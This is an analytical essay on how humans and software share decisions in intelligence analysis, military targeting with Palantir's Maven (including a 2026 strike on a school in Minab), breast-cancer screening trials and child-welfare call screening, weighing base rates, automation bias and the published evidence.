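Chess is a game in which people find it unusually hard to keep an advantage, because the rules never change and the engine has the full position, leaving no further evidence for a person to gather. In fraud detection, the machine may have only part of the evidence. A person who can obtain the rest, for example by calling a bank, may still correct more errors than they cause, even if the machine is far better at interpreting the evidence it already has.

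## Intelligence analysis and military targeting

In 2003 PayPal's co-founder Peter Thiel asked Alex Karp, a friend from law school, whether they could build software to uncover terrorist networks the way PayPal had traced thieves. They founded Palantir with three others, and the company later built the Maven Smart System, software that helped US forces choose targets in Iran in 2026. An intelligence agency's mistakes can do far greater harm than a payment company's, and the agency may never find out that it was wrong.

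### From PayPal to the intelligence agencies

Karp had a doctorate in German social philosophy and no background in spying. "We were very naive," he said in a newspaper interview that the blog Isegoria quotes. The Velvet Rocket's *Peter Thiel's Golden Touch* (2009) describes an early demonstration for intelligence officials, when Karp did not yet know that he shouldn't ask their names. The prototype resembled PayPal's fraud software but tracked the travel and money transfers of two hypothetical terror suspects. Nobody at Palantir had a security clearance or had worked with an intelligence agency. In-Q-Tel, a CIA-funded investment firm, still arranged for Palantir's engineers to meet analysts and build the product with their help.

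Thiel explains the business case for Palantir in *Zero to One*. In his view, the CIA relied too much on people, who had to sort through irrelevant information, and the National Security Agency (NSA) relied too much on computers, which could not determine with any authority whether somebody was plotting an attack. Palantir's software would flag suspicious activity for a trained analyst to review.

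Shyam Sankar, another Palantir executive, made a similar argument in a 2012 TED talk that drew on Licklider and freestyle chess. His main example was a set of about 700 personal files on foreign fighters, which US-led forces had seized from an al-Qaeda safe house in Iraq in 2007. Analysts found that a fifth of the fighters came from Libya, half of those from a single town, and that more Libyans had joined after a speech by a senior Libyan cleric. A computer can count home towns, but a person had to think of comparing the arrivals with the speech. The example supports Sankar's view that people should ask the questions, but it doesn't show that the analysts did better than they would have with a spreadsheet.

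By about 2010, Palantir's customers included the CIA, the FBI and the Marine Corps, according to Washingtonian. In *Why We Built Palantir*, co-founder Joe Lonsdale credits the software with helping to prevent dozens of attacks, though outsiders cannot check that number. *Palantir's Relationship With America's Spies Has Been Worse Than You'd Think* (Alden, 2017) reports that Karp told staff in 2015 that the CIA was "recalcitrant" and that Palantir's work with the NSA had ended.

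### What the software does for an analyst

Police and intelligence analysts used link analysis long before Palantir. The British company i2 had been selling Analyst's Notebook since the 1990s. Analysts could use it to chart the connections between people, telephones, accounts and meetings, and to lay out the same events on a timeline. But the chart was typically one analyst's document, and somebody had to gather the data first.

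Gathering the information was the harder part. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer who later ran Project Maven, began the war in Afghanistan with names in Excel tables and connections in PowerPoint diagrams. In 2011 he helped introduce Palantir's platform there. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the platform gained 250 users within eight weeks, and that combining records from different sources showed US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. The Wall Street Journal's *How team of geeks cracked spy trade* (2009) likewise describes the ability to search several data sources at once as the software's main advance.

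Suppose an informant gives an analyst a telephone number. One search finds the number on a visa application, in a seized phone and in a police report, under three spellings of the same name. The software joins these records into one person. The analyst searches for everyone who has called the number, using a graph much like the one in PayPal's Igor, and removes a taxi firm and a pharmacy from the results. A map shows that two of the remaining phones were near the same warehouse on the same three nights, and a timeline shows a money transfer between the second night and the third.

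Access controls limit what each analyst sees. Every record is labelled with its source and classification, so an analyst without clearance for intercepted calls sees the graph without those calls. The software logs each search, so an auditor can catch an analyst who looks up a neighbour.

It can also store conclusions, with the name of the person who reached them. If a colleague found out eight months ago that the warehouse belongs to a bakery with a night shift, the analyst can read that note before drawing the wrong conclusion from the map. The note helps only if it is in a system the analyst uses.

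### Why terrorists are harder to find than fraudsters

All of this starts with a lead, but a government might prefer software that finds plotters without one, by scoring everybody. Suppose 3,000 plotters live among 300 million people, and a classifier has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It would flag 2,970 of the plotters and about 3 million innocent people. By the formula used earlier for fraud, its precision is about 0.1%, or one plotter for every 1,010 innocent people. If an investigator needed one working day to clear each person, clearing the list would take more than 13,000 investigators a year.

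The base rate in this example is 0.001%, a fifteenth of the rate of fraud among European card payments. For even half of the flagged people to be plotters, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 innocent people.

A 1% error rate is also optimistic, because nobody has the data to train such a classifier. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this point in their 2006 paper *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. By predictive data mining they meant searching records for patterns that suggest future wrongdoing, without starting from a suspect. Card companies can do this because they see many frauds that resemble each other. Major terrorist attacks are rare and differ in planning and execution, so there is no reliable pattern to learn.

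Jonas and Harper wrote that a false positive in marketing wastes little more than a catalogue, while one in counterterrorism takes investigators away from real leads and exposes an innocent person to surveillance or worse.

Pretraining on unlabelled data, which has since helped payment companies, only partly resolves the first objection. A model trained this way could pick out unusual people, but the most unusual 0.1% of 300 million is 300,000 people, nearly all of whom have harmless reasons for being unusual.

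### Leads and verdicts

Defenders of data mining can reply that a flag is only a lead and that nobody proposes to arrest 3 million people. A weak signal can be useful when an analyst combines it with other information. The table shows the same imaginary classifier used in three ways.

| Who the classifier scores | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,970 | 3.0 million | 0.1% |
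| Everyone flagged once, using fresh evidence | 2,940 | 30,000 | 8.9% |
| 500 people linked to a tip, one of them a plotter | 1 | 5 | 17% |

The second row assumes that the two rounds make unrelated errors. This is hard to achieve because someone whose travel looks odd for innocent reasons may well have odd-looking phone records for the same reasons. The third row does not depend on this assumption, because a good tip raises the base rate from one in 100,000 to one in 500 before the classifier runs.

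Jonas and Harper argued that investigators should have followed links from known suspects before the attacks of 11 September 2001. US agencies were already looking for two of the hijackers that August, and shared addresses, a telephone number and a frequent flyer number connected those two to other hijackers. However, investigators reading the records at the time would not have known which of the suspects' many contacts mattered.

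Following links can also produce too many names. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, gave an example in its 2014 report on the NSA's collection of telephone records. If each number has 75 new contacts, two steps from a suspect lead to 5,625 numbers, and a third leads to more than 420,000. An analyst has to decide which branches to drop, as PayPal's analysts did, but with much weaker evidence about which are innocent.

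The record of such leads is poor. In January 2006 the New York Times reported that the NSA had sent the FBI thousands of tips after the 2001 attacks, and that FBI officials said nearly all had led to dead ends or innocent Americans. Other officials defended the programme. The oversight board, which had access to classified material, examined the telephone records programme and could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. These programmes were much cruder than what Palantir sells, but they show that sending flags to a human for review does not ensure that the flags are worth reviewing.

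### From a sensor to a strike

In military targeting, software can learn to recognise tanks and radar stations because they are easier to define than plotters and thousands of past examples exist. The military's difficulty was the volume of pictures. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery.

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI. Special forces in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Later the software sometimes helped them. It once detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human observer had seen, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested. Palantir then built the main platform, the Maven Smart System, which shows all the data on one digital map.

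CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the Army's exercises with it, together describe how a target moves through the system:

1. Satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and written reports feed the map. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024.
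2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts confirm or reject the labels.
3. Staff check which candidates are lawful targets and put them in order of priority.
4. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit a target by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The request goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it.
6. After the strike, analysts use new images to assess the damage and store the result.

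People can intervene at several of these steps, but they judge different things. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box contains a building has not confirmed who uses the building. A commander who approves a strike usually relies on both judgements.

Since late 2024 the system has also included large language models, which answer questions about the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. The first was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

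### What the published figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024, summarised in the newsletter article *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The system did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The summary does not separate missed objects from false detections, and the models have probably improved since. The figures also do not show how well analysts did when they worked with the system's labels, which is the most important comparison here.

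Much may depend on the analyst. Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects and gets 600 right. A reviewer who judges 84% of both the right and the wrong labels correctly will accept 504 right labels and 64 wrong ones, so about 11% of the accepted labels will be wrong. If the reviewer accepts nearly everything, that share will be close to 40%.

Another common figure comes from Probasco, who reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. She based the study on interviews and a visit to a development exercise, and deliberately left out operational details. She does not define "performance" or give an error rate for either team. The Corps also worked on exercises, which end with live fire at practice targets, while the earlier team was fighting a war. The hundredfold saving in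 staff may be real, but it does little to show whether the smaller team chose its targets as well.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person making each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

In the first 24 hours of the war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. That is one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared much of the list in advance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The White House said that all were legitimate military targets, while news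 organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

A count of strikes includes the mistaken ones. If 99% of 13,000 targets were correct, 130 would be wrong. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's claim that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If the error rate stayed the same, people would have five times as many mistakes to catch each day.

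### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, although published counts differ. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

The school building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), workers added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as military.

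Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who assembled the strike never saw the note. They entered the outdated record into Maven with other candidates, and its output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day.

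Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why, but taking the absence of a warning to mean that the data is sound is a form of automation bias. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation.

Teams that work to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% across the Defense Department, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

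The extent to which AI was to blame is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to the kind of human error common in war. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data.

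The March and September accounts are fairly consistent. People created the outdated record and failed to correct it, and staff working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. But the software let staff choose it much faster, and some of them thought the software had checked things it had not. A reviewer with ten minutes, an ordinary map and instructions to look for civilians would have had a good chance of finding the school.

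After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. The earlier version apparently did not give reviewers reasons to doubt a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how often the functions had missed one.

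Legal responsibility is disputed too. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had bombed the school, and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

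The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing its findings. According to KEYT, members of Congress say that an independent officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) describes an October Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the campaign in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

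### What to do with the time saved

The military's case for Maven starts with how targeting worked before it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems and could make an error each time. Cukor says that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, more than the 85% spent on preparation in Licklider's log. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, argues that the tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

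Better information could also save lives. In 2021 a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another thinks an algorithm would have prevented a case of friendly fire that he witnessed in 2011. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can test them. Maven's map can also outline schools, hospitals and other protected places in blue, if somebody has entered them.

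Whether faster preparation makes targeting more careful depends on what commanders do with the time saved. An analyst might spend 100 minutes on a target, 97 gathering data and three thinking about it. If software cuts the gathering to seven minutes, the analyst could spend 93 minutes thinking about the same target, or process ten targets in the same 100 minutes and still think about each for only three. The first use of the time would support CSIS's statement that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the Pentagon publicises figures such as targets struck per day, which gives commanders a reason to process more targets instead.

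Critics think the military has taken the second course. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine's output. An officer quoted in Manson's book described quickly agreeing with the algorithm's detections: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That officer may have been approving obvious tanks, and fast agreement would be reasonable if the labels were nearly always right. But outsiders can't tell whether such officers are using skill or approving out of habit without a record of how often they catch a wrong label.

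Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check whether a target is legitimate. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

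Some commanders expect the human role to shrink further. General Chris Donahue led the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to send Ukraine the locations of Russian forces, as many as 267 on one day. Manson reports his view that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

### Do the tools improve analysts' judgement?

No public study has compared the accuracy of analysts with and without Palantir's software or Maven on the same real cases. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI "remain untested". Secret tests may exist, and the agencies have good reasons not to publish details that would help an enemy. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but its popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, since people may like a system because it saves them work.

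Intelligence agencies have long advised analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which they list the possible explanations and check every piece of evidence against each one. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a test of the technique with working intelligence analysts. Those who had trained in it and used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who worked as they pleased. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. Software that combines several independent judgements might therefore help more than software that guides one person's reasoning.

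In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to trained officers. It still raises the question of how much Maven's many new users know about its limits, given that some Central Command staff expected warnings the system was not built to give.

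The Pentagon could measure this by planting outdated records in exercise target lists, as a bank plants known frauds in a review queue. One group of officers would work with Maven and another without it, under the same time limits, and examiners would count how many protected sites each group approved as targets. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, wants similar checks after real strikes. He told O'Connor that the greatest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. He also says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management platform.

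## Medical screening and child protection

Breast screening studies have compared radiologists working with and without AI on the same kind of case, a comparison that is missing in intelligence work. In two studies with more than 560,000 women in total, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists who did not. The evidence in child protection is more limited. Much of it comes from one American county, where call screeners have used a risk score since 2016 and where a software fault revealed how they respond to wrong scores.

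### One reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In doubtful cases, radiologists meet to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Nearly all screening mammograms show no cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, a score determined whether an examination needed a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. From a score of 8 upwards, the program could also mark suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists first read the image without these marks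 and then switched them on, but they could see the score from the start, so it may still have anchored their judgment. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to choose which group's images they would read. They found 338 cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 262 among 52,872 women screened without it. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

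The radiologists recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without it. They also found 76 more cancers with AI, so the number of false positives was almost the same (772 against 765). The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Removing a second reader cannot alone reveal more cancers, so the extra detections presumably came from the AI's scores and marks, which showed radiologists where to look more closely.

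### Cancers found between screenings

Finding more cancers is useful only if it prevents serious illness. The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening, is therefore a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the number of interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

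There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did so. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptive results.

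Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, rose from 73.8% without AI (262 of 355 known cancers) to 80.5% with it (338 of 420). Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so the difference in totals needs explaining. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years. Unless this difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some may have been growing so slowly that the women never needed treatment.

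The trial is good evidence for replacing the second reader with this program on nine-tenths of images. Many Swedish regions have already started to do so, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### An alert after the first judgement

The German PRAIM study tested a different design, in which two radiologists still read every examination and one or both could use an AI program from the company Vara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023.

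The program tagged 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used what Vara calls a safety net. The radiologist first read the image without help, and if they judged it normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to look again. The program displayed no prediction for the remaining examinations, about 40%.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is most of the difference in detection between the two groups, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and longer follow-up should show how many of those women had cancer.

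| | MASAI, AI | MASAI, no AI | PRAIM, AI | PRAIM, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |

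The PRAIM rates are weaker evidence because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the program. Some read the images tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because Vara's viewer at first had no synchronised zoom. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis and adjust for this behaviour. Before the adjustment, radiologists recalled more women with AI than without (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000). After it, they recalled slightly fewer (37.4 versus 38.3). Vara employees were among the study's authors.

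More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. The Swedish result is more reassuring on this point because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive.

### Images that nobody reads

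At least one radiologist read every image in both studies. A health service could save far more time if it let software clear the low-risk images alone, and PRAIM gives an idea of how many cancers it would miss. Among 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the program had tagged as normal, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. They recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer found, compared with six across the whole group. Radiologists using the program spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these examinations. At that rate, two readers would have worked for about 170 hours per cancer found.

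Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these images, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% fewer readings.

The normal tag may have made radiologists less careful. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of the two radiologists used the program, and 2.3 when neither did. Automation bias could explain this difference, but so could chance or the radiologists' choice of which images to read with the program. They also recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged examinations when using the program than without it, which does not suggest careless reading.

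A Spanish trial has since tested the idea more directly. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), software cleared the low-risk examinations among 31,301 women, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had a standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women. The AI method cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and the increase was too large to meet the trial's standard. Cleared examinations cannot lead to recalls, so the extra recalls must have come from the examinations that radiologists read.

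*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the scores that an AI system gave to 1,254 past cancers. Of the 949 that radiologists had found at screening, 26 (2.7%) scored 7 or lower and would have been missed if software had cleared those images without a radiologist. Of the 305 interval cancers, which were diagnosed after radiologists had read the images and passed them, 109 scored 7 or lower. Removing the radiologist would not have caused those 109 misses, but they show that a low score does not guarantee health.

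The evidence for leaving some images unread is promising but not yet strong enough. MASAI supports going from two readers to one, and none of these studies followed women whose images no radiologist had read. The remaining reader also protects against faults in the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system needed new thresholds when it ran on live cases at 12 British sites, because the images differed from the earlier test data. Random audits could replace the reader as a safeguard, but they would have to be very large. At PRAIM's rate, 10,000 audited images would contain about one cancer that a radiologist could find. If a fault tripled that rate, the audit would find about four, an increase that could also be due to chance.

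### Predictions that did not help

Showing radiologists an AI's predictions does not reliably improve their diagnoses. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, either alone or with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Agarwal and colleagues judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

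The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved towards those predictions but on average became no more accurate. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made assessments worse when radiologists were already confident that the patient was healthy.

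Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. If *q* is the radiologist's own odds that the patient has the condition and *k* is the factor by which the AI's prediction seems to multiply those odds, then

new odds = *k*^*b* × *q*^*d*.

A radiologist who gave full weight to both the AI's prediction and their own reading would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were *b* = 0.26 for the AI's prediction and *d* = 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading, so radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. They also mistakenly treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

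Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the probability for one patient at 20%, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's estimate is above the base rate, so it looks like new evidence of disease, with *k* at about 3.9. The model predicts that the radiologist will move to about 30%, which is too low if the AI's evidence is new to the radiologist. But if both estimates rest on the same faint shadow, the radiologist has already counted it and should perhaps not move at all. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but make the second one worse.

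In their calculations, the best arrangement usually gave each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction, which is similar to learning to defer. For airspace opacity, a common finding, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Nobody has tried this policy on live patients, and the calculations are based on a 2019 algorithm and radiologists who were new to it. If radiologists learned with practice to combine the evidence better, as they might, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

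These results seem to conflict with the screening studies, but differences in design may explain this. PRAIM's program gave no prediction on the uncertain cases, where Agarwal and colleagues found that predictions did harm. Its alert also marked a place on the image that the radiologist could check, which is more useful than a probability. And the screening studies compared radiologists using AI with other radiologists, never with the AI alone. They show what Vaccaro and colleagues' review calls augmentation, but leave open whether radiologists using AI do better than the AI alone.

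### A score for calls about children

People who screen calls about possible child neglect have no test that can settle a suspicion the way a biopsy usually can for breast cancer. Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide which families to investigate.

State law requires the county to investigate some reports, including those of bodily injury and sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate others, such as reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These discretionary reports made up 79% of referrals in 2017.

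The tool's first version used county records on everyone connected with a call. These covered demographics, past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). One model estimated the probability that the county would place the child outside the home, and another estimated the probability of another call about the child. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the case.

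The screener saw that one number without an explanation, but also had the caller's account and could look up the underlying records. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still reject it with a supervisor's approval. Over two years, staff followed this label in 61% of cases, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

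The county has since revised the tool. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A brief from Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines it more narrowly as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. Removal is only a proxy for harm. A judge can order it only if the case reaches court, so a child in danger whom nobody reports counts as safe in the training data.

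### When the score was wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. As a result, some screeners had seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

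The tool changed which calls screeners investigated, although the overall share stayed at about 45% after the launch. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the correct score, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score, though. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The outcomes supported their decisions, since more than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

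They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. That 57% is well above the overall average, although the correct scores for many of those families may also have been high.

This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors in real work, but the screeners could see the correct history in the county's own records and were restoring information that the software had lost. The study measures their success mainly by how closely their decisions matched the score the tool should have displayed, so it provides little evidence about cases where even a correct score would mislead. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who have always worked with a score would do as well.

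Overall accuracy is harder to judge. After the launch, 21% of investigations led to new services, up from 18%, which suggests that screeners chose better. But the independent evaluation the county commissioned, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that accuracy may have fallen slightly on one measure.

### Racial disparities

Families who rely on public services leave more records than families who pay for private help, so the tool could rate them as riskier for the same behaviour. An Associated Press review raised the concern that tools of this kind could reinforce racial disparities in child welfare.

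De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the launch worsened disparities in screening. The share of calls that led to an investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among the highest-risk cases, the share rose for both groups, a little more for white children. In those cases, the share did not appear to vary with the poverty of the family's neighbourhood.

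That comparison, of screeners before and after they had the tool, doesn't show what the tool would do alone. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined this in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a study of four years of the county's decisions. If the algorithm alone had chosen which calls to investigate, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20%. With the screeners' decisions, it was 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account.

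This is a strong argument against automating the decision with that version of the tool, but it depends on a hypothetical rule, since the county has always left the choice to staff. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. Judging fairness would require knowing the true risk to children in both groups, including those whose cases the screeners turned down.

### How both fields differ from fraud detection

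| | Card fraud | Breast screening | Child protection calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the sought case is | 0.015% of European card payments | About 0.6% of women screened | 21% of investigations lead to new services |
| When the outcome becomes known | Up to months later, when the cardholder disputes the payment | Soon after a recall, or up to two years later for a missed cancer | After an investigation, or perhaps never for a rejected call |
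| Opponents who adapt | Thieves, within minutes | None | Few |
| Cost of a missed case | Mostly money | Later treatment, possibly death | Continued neglect or injury, possibly death |
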